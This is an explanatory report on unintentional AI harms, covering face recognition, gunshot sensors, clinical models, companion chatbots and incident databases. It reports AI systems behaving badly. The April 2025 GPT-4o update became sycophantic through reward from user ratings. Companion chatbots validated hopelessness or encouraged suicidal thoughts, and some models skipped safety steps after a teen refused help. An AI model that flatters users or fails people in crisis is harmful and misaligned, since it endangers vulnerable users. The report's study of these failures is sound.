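If a face-matching program searches a database that doesn't include the culprit, the best match is an innocent person who looks like the culprit. A larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike. Suppose the program wrongly matches one innocent face in a million and police search ten million photographs. They should expect about ten innocent matches and at most one correct one, so without other evidence, any particular match has at most about a one in eleven chance of being the culprit.

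Robert Williams's case shows how a match can turn into an arrest. In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police ran a still from the shop's camera through face recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Williams. The report on the match included a warning that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

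The line-up added little to the evidence from the face match. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so it is unsurprising that someone who knew the thief only from that video picked him too. An alibi, phone records or stolen goods would have provided independent evidence. The city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000, and its police agreed not to make arrests based only on a face match or on a line-up that directly follows one.

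Similar arrests have continued elsewhere. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert Williams, after a face match and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after face matches in the AI Incident Database and classes them as AI failures. That makes sense if the software is meant to name the culprit. But the warning on Robert Williams's report implied that it is meant to suggest people who look similar, in which case the larger mistake was treating a suggestion as an identification.

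Courts have made a similar mistake with risk scores. Suresh and Guttag note that judges sometimes make "off-label" use of tools that predict reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence. A Wisconsin judge later reduced a defendant's sentence on appeal and admitted that a score from one such tool, COMPAS, had led him to impose a harsher one. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool's creator had testified in the case that he did not design it for sentencing. Even an accurate prediction of who will reoffend doesn't establish how much punishment someone deserves.

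### The gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school used software from a company called Omnilert to look for guns in its camera footage. The alert reached the police in five steps:

1. The software flagged Allen's crisp packet, or the way he was holding it, as a possible gun.
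2. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed it to the school district's safety team.
3. The safety team saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert.
4. The principal, who did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station.
5. Officers arrived in several cars with their guns drawn, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found no weapon.

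The software made a mistake, but false alarms are normal for a system that looks for something so rare. By the PPV formula, even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if almost nobody it films has a gun. The system therefore depended on someone checking the picture before armed police became involved. Someone checked it correctly, but the result didn't reach the principal in time.

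Omnilert said the process had worked as intended. Its own part arguably did work, since the software and reviewers passed a possible threat to the school district for a decision. But the district had two routes from an alert to the police, and cancelling the alert blocked only one of them. A simple fix would be to let only the safety team call the police about a camera alert, unless someone at the school has seen a weapon. This could delay the response to a real gun if the team is slow, so the district would have to practise and time the procedure.

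### Gunshot sensors and shift schedules

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire and tells the police where to look. Chicago began rolling it out in 2016. Because police districts got it at different times, the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares could measure its effect on ordinary emergency calls. Hoffmann reports their finding that police were making about 70 ShotSpotter dispatches a day, twice as many as in the period before. With ShotSpotter in place, police took about a minute longer to send officers to urgent 911 calls and nearly two minutes longer to arrive. Officers were also less likely to make an arrest at the scene.

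This harm can occur even if every alert is correct. If two officers spend half an hour on each of 70 alerts a day, that takes 70 officer-hours during which they can't answer other calls. A city can avoid the delay by hiring more officers or sending them to fewer alerts, but better microphones would help only if they reduced the number of alerts.

Chicago's inspector general reviewed about 50,000 ShotSpotter alerts from 2020 and 2021 and found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime in only 9.1% of them. The share caused by real gunshots was probably higher, because a shooter can leave before the police arrive. Supporters of ShotSpotter argue that it can bring help to gunshot victims when nobody calls 911. The study of response times does not compare that benefit with the delays. Mayor Brandon Johnson ended the contract, and the system went offline in September 2024 despite opposition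 from much of the city council.

Starbucks used scheduling software that matched shifts to predicted customer traffic. This saved money, but it also moved the uncertainty about customer numbers from the company to its workers, who could not plan childcare, a second job or their monthly budget. The software could have produced steadier shifts if Starbucks had asked for them. After The New York Times reported this in 2014, the company promised to post schedules at least a week ahead and to stop giving people a late closing shift followed by an early opening one. A year later, the newspaper found that many employees still had erratic schedules.

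A later experiment at the clothing chain Gap casts doubt on the assumption that workers must accept erratic hours for a business to do well. Joan Williams and colleagues randomly assigned 28 shops either to adopt steadier shifts or to continue as before. They reported in 2018 that sales rose by a median of 7% in the shops with steadier shifts. However, the sample was small, and clothing shops differ from cafés.

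### Which precautions work?

Local testing is the best-supported way to find a mismatch between a system and its setting. The tests of Epic's first model revealed problems that the vendor's own figures had not shown, and the 2026 study found large differences even between hospitals that had all trained the new version on their own patients. Yet only 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, according to a survey that Nong and colleagues published in 2025.

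A hospital needs about 92 patients with sepsis to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate, that means following about 5,100 patients, which took MetroHealth less than three weeks. A small rural hospital might need many months and would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals.

For a public chatbot, the equivalent is a test with members of the public. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

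A silent trial runs the system on real cases but hides its output from the people making decisions. This avoids a problem in Wong's study, where an alert might prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. The study used those orders to identify sepsis, so an alert could lead to the evidence that it was correct. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. After the new version took over, the researchers did run the old one silently, which let them compare the two on the same patients. A hospital that has never used such a model can run a silent trial more easily.

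Silent trials can't show how people will react. In Chicago, a silent trial would have let evaluators count the alerts and estimate the extra work, but not measure the delay to 911 calls. Suresh and Guttag cite Megan Stevenson's study of risk scores in Kentucky, where evaluating the tool in isolation gave a very unrealistic picture of its benefits and consequences. A better way to find such effects is to introduce a tool in a few randomly chosen places first and compare them with the rest. Chicago's gradual roll-out allowed a comparison of this kind, but the results came years after the system was in use.

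Impact assessments are meant to find these side effects before a deployer adopts a system. The deployer studies the setting and asks the people the system will affect what could go wrong. Hoffmann recommends these assessments for integration harm and points to the EU's AI Act, which requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. But Hoffmann offers no evidence that assessments reduce harm in practice. A few conversations with Starbucks staff would plausibly have revealed the problem with short notice, but a company that already knows about a problem may decide to accept it.

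Withdrawing a system stops the harm it causes directly, but also ends any benefit. Chicago's withdrawal should have freed officers to answer 911 calls, though the study of the roll-out does not show whether response times recovered after the system went offline. Replacing a system can be better when a clearly superior version exists, as with Epic's sepsis model, but the old version was still running at more than 100 organisations nearly three years after Epic released the new one.

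## What goes wrong when chatbots talk with children and people in crisis?

A chatbot that is fine for most adults can be dangerous for a child, or for an adult who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. It usually has no information about who is typing. It tends to agree with the user, its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and nobody else sees what it writes. Much of this is integration harm, because the danger depends on who is using the product.

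A chatbot has only the user's words and perhaps a birth date the user typed when opening the account, so it cannot see that a user is 13 the way a teacher can. Chatbots also tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. This does little harm when an adult is choosing a holiday, but a man who believes his neighbours can read his thoughts may become more certain if the chatbot goes along with the idea.

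In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured this effect using the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the tested models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. When the models were given 350 more messages from earlier in the chat, they failed 41.1% of the time. A different model had written the earlier replies, so the tested models were continuing conversations that had already gone wrong, and they might have steered the same person differently from the start.

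In a hospital, a doctor is supposed to check a transcript before anyone relies on it. When a teenager talks to a chatbot alone at night, the teenager is both the user and the person affected, so nobody else is there to catch the chatbot's errors.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

Reports of AI harming children mostly concern how companies and institutions deploy it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a minor or plausibly could have. It attributed 779 (59%) mainly to human, organisational or contextual failures in deployment, 297 (22%) to misuse and 196 (15%) to the model's behaviour. The other 59 concerned privacy and data handling.

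Jiao and colleagues assigned each incident one main cause, the one most directly involved in the harm. In 2023, for example, Snap put a chatbot called My AI into Snapchat, an app with many teenage users. It discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. When a Washington Post columnist told it he was 15 and planning a birthday party, it advised him on how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis. An adult could ask for the same advice without much risk, so Jiao and colleagues treat My AI as mainly a deployment failure. Assigning one main cause leaves out contributing causes, such as a model's failure to adjust its answers to a user's stated age.

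Other coders might have classified some incidents differently. Jiao and colleagues put the false gun alert triggered by Taki Allen's crisp packet under model behaviour, although they write that the procedure around the software made the error severe. They also list the lack of human confirmation as a contributing failure, but the district's safety team had cancelled the alert.

Two people coded each incident, and their agreement on causes in a sample of 150 was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The coders disagreed most about neighbouring categories, such as breaking social norms and breaking regulations. Both count as deployment failures, so the broad totals are probably more reliable than the finer ones.

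The study provides less evidence about chatbots than its size suggests, because a third of the incidents involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation, and others involved video recommendations or robotaxis. Over-reliance or misleading human-like design, the category closest to companion chatbots, was the main cause in 146 incidents.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with characters based on celebrities and fiction, or create their own. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the characters often describe their own facial expressions and gestures. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company marketed the product as "AI that feels alive".

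Many of Character.AI's users were children. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice from a group of state attorneys general. It cites company records, quoted in a Kentucky lawsuit, that show more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. The true number of children was probably higher, since a child could enter an earlier birth year.

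In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that year. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families made similar claims. In early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no trial determined whether its chatbot had caused his death.

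Kentucky sued in January 2026, alleging that the design led users to become emotionally attached and that children could easily get around the age limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The company told reporters that it was reviewing the claims and that user safety was its highest priority. The other states say their investigations found possible violations, including characters that allegedly posed as licensed professionals.

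After the first lawsuits, Character.AI added pop-ups that directed users to mental health services. In October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), it planned to limit users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, reduce that limit over the following weeks, and end their open-ended chats by 25 November. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters. The company combined its own age-estimation model with outside services to identify minors.

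The attorneys general call these changes insufficient. The ban covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, and it does not cover the Stories feature. It is also voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it. The company has not published evidence of how many minors the ban missed.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). The states wanted any buyer to check ages by more than a declared birth date, restrict minors' open-ended chats and remove characters that claim to be doctors or therapists. They also wanted all users to be able to delete their data before any sale.

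### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI traces the problem to the last stage of training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, various reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

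Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 with users. The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone. If both signals count equally, the flattering answer averages 7.5 and the candid one 6.5, even though nobody has told the model to flatter.

The update then did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but this trial, like the thumbs-up signal, rewarded answers that pleased people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

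By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes run an extra trial with volunteers. Behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a release even when the metrics look good.

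This account comes from the company, which called its explanation an early assessment. It shows that the model's behaviour changed and that the change went undetected in review, but it does not document harm to any particular user. Such harm would be hard to trace because users were exposed for only four days.

### How many people are in crisis, and does the chatbot help or harm them?

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

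| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The figures are also uncertain. The signs are so rare that many of the flags may be false, as with sepsis alarms, but the count could also miss people who only hint at their distress.

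The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them. Using AI for emotional support is also common. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice.

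Some users say they benefit. In a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The study had no comparison group, but it would be wrong to dismiss these accounts while accepting accounts of harm. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes earlier research in which users valued the emotional validation and the chance to rehearse social situations. That research also found increases in several kinds of distressed language among companion users.

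Longer-term studies are hard to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned, and participants may have turned to chatbots because their friendships were already fading.

A randomised trial avoids this problem because the participants don't choose their group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. The trial was too small and short to show much about how months of chatting might affect a vulnerable teenager.

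In an individual death, the chat log can show that the chatbot missed a warning or encouraged a dangerous idea, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. So it can be clear that a safeguard failed even when nobody can establish whether the failure caused the death.

### Tests of current chatbots

Since researchers can't ethically expose suicidal people to an unsafe chatbot, they have language models play the users. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 such conversations with products available to the public between May and July. The six simulated people ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow, and each was simulated both with suicidal thoughts and with an explicit suicide plan. Another model counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness or discouraging professional care.

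| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "therapist" | 92.5% |

Even the two best products behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations. The risk extends beyond companion apps to general chatbots such as Grok, which usually recognised the crisis but still responded badly. Once the person revealed a plan, Grok did worse, while GPT-5.5 did better.

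The ranking relies on verdicts from an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's own chatbot. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but not the model's verdicts. The gaps between the best and worst products are probably too large for these problems to explain, but the problems could easily change the order of products with similar scores.

Mock and colleagues tested 18 newer or comparable chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. Clinicians wrote the 106 scenarios on which the conversations were based and helped develop 22 safety criteria. The team ran the conversations both without special instructions and with a prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the model to prioritise safety and avoid emotional dependence.

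The prompt reduced the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every chatbot improved. With the prompt, rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. These figures are strict because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. The prompt also gave safety instructions along with the age, so the improvement can't be credited to the age alone.

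Failures involving emotional dependence, such as a chatbot playing a boyfriend, fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved answers only partly met the standard. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52% and are apparently harder to fix.

The researchers also copied conversations at a chosen point and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and 9.9 with it. Some models' saved reasoning showed that they skipped a safety step because the teenager had already declined help, though a teenager at risk may refuse help at first and still need it.

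The type of crisis matters for adults too. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), every model failed in fewer than 6% of conversations about distress alone, but when the user was also delusional, some smaller open models almost never intervened. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed safe but was more dismissive than GPT-5.5, and a person who feels dismissed may leave for a less careful chatbot.

### Age checks, crisis referrals and other remedies

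A special mode for teenagers only helps if the company knows which users are teenagers. Users can easily lie about their birth date, and software that guesses age can be badly wrong. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tested general AI models on children's voices. Gemini's estimates for children aged 5 to 10 ranged from 3.3 to 13.3 years. In one test, 67.9% of the children were misclassified at least once over repeated queries.

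A child may need only one mistake by an age check to get in, so services should limit retries. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of error, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one error. The voice results come from young children and don't show how well a specialised service would tell a 17-year-old from an adult. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) proposes inferring age from the conversation itself, which would work without a camera or an identity document.

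Identity documents are more reliable, but collecting them risks exposing them. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said a breach at an outside supplier may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the supplier had used in age disputes. A sensible compromise is to use the teenage settings whenever a user's age is uncertain and ask for proof only from adults who want to turn them off.

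Companion apps often lack a minimum safeguard, crisis referral. In Liao's tests, coverage of crisis referral was 5.4% for companion apps and 82.9% for general chatbots. OpenAI's clinicians judged that an October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is good evidence that training can improve responses, though OpenAI chose the test and the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. None of these studies measured whether people called a helpline or were safer afterwards.

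The evidence for limiting long sessions is weaker. ChatGPT now suggests breaks, but the *DelusionEval* result concerned the amount of earlier conversation, not the hours spent chatting. If a user takes a break and continues the same chat, the model still has the whole history. Starting a new chat without saved memories might help more. OpenAI says its newer models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, so better training may also reduce the problem. In simulated chats, *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that adapting each reply to signs of delusion substantially reduced the growth of delusional language.

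Parental controls are one of the few remedies that involve a third person. OpenAI introduced them in September 2025, after announcing its plans (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). A parent can link to a teenager's account, set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. But the teenager has to accept the link and can use another account or another chatbot. An alert may also be dangerous if the parent is the source of the harm. Mock and colleagues note that teenagers often fear that telling a professional about self-harm will lead to a call home, so some may hide more from a chatbot that alerts their parents. No study cited here measures whether these controls reduce harm. For some families, it would be safer to alert a trusted adult chosen by the teenager.

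Laws can make voluntary safeguards harder to drop. New York has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users since November 2025, and California has since January 2026. When a company knows a user is a minor, California also requires the chatbot to remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Three hours is a long time in a crisis, and a company that doesn't know a user's age may never send the reminder.

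It is too early to say how well these laws work. Liao's team found that companion apps made very few referrals months after both laws took effect, but the team works for Singapore's media regulator and set its scenarios there, so the apps may not have applied American rules. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. Those reports will be more useful if the state also tests the chatbots, because a company can count only the crises its system detects.

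## How common are these harms, and what can incident records show?

Nobody knows how often AI systems that do not act on their own cause harm. The broadest evidence comes from public collections of AI incidents, which suggest that about half of reported incidents, or somewhat more, are unintentional. These collections consist mostly of cases that journalists wrote about, so they can show that a kind of harm happens, and often how, but not how common it is.

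### How a harm becomes a record

Experts and members of the public submit news articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors combine all the articles about one event into a single numbered incident. The database's guide, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event", so the count includes unproven accusations and near misses. The AIAAIC Repository, also maintained by hand, covers controversies as well as incidents. The OECD runs a monitor that groups news articles automatically.

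These databases count stories rather than people harmed, so a case like the British visa scandal can be a single entry no matter how many people lost their visas. By contrast, Charlotin's list held 2,334 cases by late November, though it covers only hallucinations in court. The AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of harm, had reached only incident number 1,618 by the end of July, as its editor Daniel Atherton reported in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

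The databases also miss many of each other's cases. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database. Only six appeared in both.

### What three analyses found

Researchers study what causes the harm by reading a set of incidents and sorting them into categories, which they call coding. Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms of harm from incidents that were not randomly selected, so she then tested them on a random sample of 200. AI failures contributed to 89 of these, more than any other mechanism. In 48, someone apparently meant to do harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether they had misused an ordinary product or used one built to cause harm.

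The counts do not add up to 200 because several mechanisms can contribute to one incident. Hoffmann concluded that most incidents were unintentional, partly because she assumed no intent when the evidence was unclear. The 89 incidents she classed as AI failures include crashes of cars with driver assistance, so that figure does not count harm from non-agentic systems alone.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). Two researchers independently coded most of the incidents and discussed every disagreement. They recorded up to two harms and every contributing failure for each incident. The table shows the most common failures and those most relevant here.

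| Failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud with a cloned voice | 198 |
| Problematic data collection, such as training on people's work without their consent | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as AI art where people expected an artist's work | 80 |
| Hallucination | 56 |
| Improper use, where someone used AI for professional work and did not properly check it | 23 |

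Li and colleagues found use-related failures in 301 incidents. These include malicious, undisclosed and improper use, plus seven disputes over whether someone had used AI. The four counts add up to 308 because some incidents had more than one such failure. Hallucination and improper use also overlap, since a brief with invented cases counts as both. Between 56 and 79 incidents, or 11% to 16%, therefore involved hallucination, improper use or both.

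Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake nude image or a magazine flooded with AI-written submissions. Among people who had used it, hallucination was the most common cause of harm. Li and colleagues contrast the high share of harm to non-users with a 2024 analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Generative AI may really differ in whom it harms, but Velázquez's team used language models to classify the incidents, so the methods may also explain part of the gap.

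Leaks barely appear in these records. Li and colleagues coded only ten incidents as disclosure of private information and three as exposure. Most of the incidents that combined a privacy harm with problematic data collection concerned how developers gathered training data. The low counts fit Dragos's finding that the three breached AI providers did not know about the thefts until Dragos told them, since leaks that nobody notices don't become news stories.

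Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, asked whether companies tell investors about the kinds of harm their AI causes. They collected 9,001 incidents from all three databases and had a language model label each one. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100. They then looked for companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after.

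In half of these cases, the companies never mentioned that type of risk in their filings. They mentioned 67% of the risks involving system failures, such as false information or malfunctions, but only 2% of those involving harm to society, such as damage to the news environment. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, so their filings can't make up for what the press misses.

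The team also labelled whether each harm came from using the system for its intended purpose or from misuse. An incident counts as "within purpose" if someone used the system for what it is evidently for, even if the system made errors or was biased. "Misuse" means any use that conflicts with the provider's purpose, even without bad intentions. A judge who used the COMPAS risk score to set a sentence could therefore count as misusing it. Hoffmann, however, uses the word only for people who mean to do harm.

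The paper breaks down its main results by type of risk instead, and these depend heavily on which incidents are included. Malicious actors and misuse accounted for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 with matching filings. One reason is that scams and deepfakes often can't be traced to a company. The smaller set also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any other company in the study except Alphabet, Google's owner.

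### One court filing, four classifications

The answer also depends on the categories used. The table shows how four schemes would probably classify the Avianca brief, which cited invented court decisions. One scheme comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of events related to AI agents.

| Scheme | Labels per incident | Probable classification |
|---|---|---|
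| Allmendinger and colleagues | One type of risk | False or misleading information, a system failure |
| Kumar and colleagues | One causal role | A human acted on the output |
| Li and colleagues | Every failure that applies | Hallucination and improper use |
| Hoffmann | Every mechanism that applies | AI failure and failure of human oversight |

A hundred briefs like this would appear as system failures in the first count and as cases of people acting on what an AI produced in the second. Neither count is wrong, but a reader who saw only the first might conclude that better models were the whole solution. The analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children attributed 59% mainly to deployment, a figure that also depended on choosing one main cause for each incident.

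The AI Incident Tracker from the MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database, and currently labels about half of them as intentional. Malicious actors are the largest risk category, mostly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

These labels are uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test in which two experts rated ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After the team rewrote some instructions, the best language model agreed with the experts' joint answers at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. However, ten incidents are too few to be conclusive.

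The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* now puts 26% of incidents in the "high risk" class of the EU's AI Act, down from 35% in an earlier version. New incidents alone could explain the fall only if the database had grown by about a third without adding any high-risk cases, so some of the change probably comes from relabelling old incidents.

### Which way the records are skewed

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

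recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

The number of reported incidents is known, but the amount of AI use, the harm per use and the share of harms that get reported are not. Booth (2026) writes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That could happen if AI use doubled while harm per use fell by a quarter, or if journalists covered 50% more cases and nothing else changed. Atherton told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise.

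Without a count of uses, the total number of incidents can't show whether each use of AI is becoming safer or more dangerous. A rising total may make AI look more dangerous even when each use is becoming safer. Topaz's team avoided this problem in their audit of biomedical papers. They knew how many papers they had checked, so they could show that the share with a fabricated reference had risen.

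Press attention probably makes deliberate harm look more common than it is. A deepfake of a politician is more newsworthy than a bad staff rota, and Hoffmann expects the database to underrepresent integration harm for this reason. The overall effect on the deliberate share is not certain, because many deliberate harms also stay out of the news. Someone who loses money to a voice-cloning scam, for example, may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. The databases also overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries, according to Allmendinger and colleagues.

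Unreviewed AI output looks rarer than it is because people hide some of their AI use at work. Li and colleagues note that people who use AI without permission have a reason to conceal it. An employee who finds an invented figure in a report can correct it without telling anyone, and a client who doesn't notice the error won't complain. Courts may look worse than other workplaces only because lawyers' errors are harder to hide.

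The records also miss harms that build up slowly. If a companion chatbot gradually replaces a teenager's friendships, there may be no single day when an incident happened. Integration harm is especially undercounted because it is often small for each person and spread over many people. Starbucks's schedules got into the records after a newspaper investigated them, but most employers never get that attention.

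Delays in recording harms make recent months look safer than they were. Allmendinger and colleagues found that records were dated a median of 117 days after the harm began, in cases where both dates were known. Editors can add a record much later than that. The AI Incident Database gained 109 incident ID numbers from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. Atherton warns that new records do not all describe recent events, so this 36% increase doesn't show that harm rose by 36%.

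Some practices raise the numbers instead. The AI Incident Database includes allegations and near misses, and Li's team assumed harm when a report did not establish whether anyone was harmed. In one case, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The researchers coded the decision as wrong, although nobody knew whether it was.

### How much of the harm is unintentional?

Despite their different methods, the analyses give broadly similar answers about deliberate harm.

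| Analysis | Incidents | Share that was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | Random 200 from the AI Incident Database | At least 24% |
| Li and colleagues | 499 involving generative AI | 40% (malicious use) |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 from three databases | 43% (malicious actors and misuse) |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | The whole AI Incident Database | About half |

All four analyses draw on the AI Incident Database, so they are not independent measurements. They support a rough estimate that half to three-fifths of reported incidents did not involve someone who set out to do harm. Hoffmann's share could be higher.

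Ordinary use of non-agentic systems must account for a smaller share than the whole unintentional group, which also contains car crashes, disputes over training data and accidents with robots. None of the analyses separates these from cases such as a false medical note or a badly chosen risk score. The closest partial figure is the 11% to 16% of Li's incidents that involved hallucination or improper use, and it covers only generative AI. Incident records are especially likely to miss hidden use and slow harms, so they are a poor basis for calling harms from ordinary use rare.

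### Do the databases separate agents from other systems?

The general databases do not yet reliably separate agents from other AI systems. Some incidents carry an "agentic" tag, but Wang and colleagues also had to search for product names and for words in titles. They found 695 incidents. They then checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected, and 23 of these also qualified, which suggests that they missed about 230 in all. Their definition of an agent is also broad enough to include chatbots, so their cases include Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling a journalist in 2023 that it loved him.

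The OECD monitor records how much autonomy a system has, but this doesn't identify agents either. The monitor gives the label "human-out-of-the-loop" both to the systems that recommend posts on Meta's platforms and to an AI pilot for an unmanned combat jet. Researchers can add the distinction themselves. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), for example, used two language models to code some 1,400 incidents and reports separate findings for agentic systems.

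Kumar's registry separates incidents in which an AI system acted (380 of 487 records) from those in which a person acted on its output (36). In another 69, the AI was the target, and in the remaining two, someone only got it to produce something. Real harm occurred in 31 of the 36 cases where a person acted on the output and in 124 of the 380 where the system acted.

This does not mean that output used by people is more dangerous. The registry includes 285 reports of security flaws and research demonstrations, only five of which involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their figures as failure rates. The registry also excludes older kinds of software that decide who is eligible, so it would not include a case like the Arkansas care algorithm.

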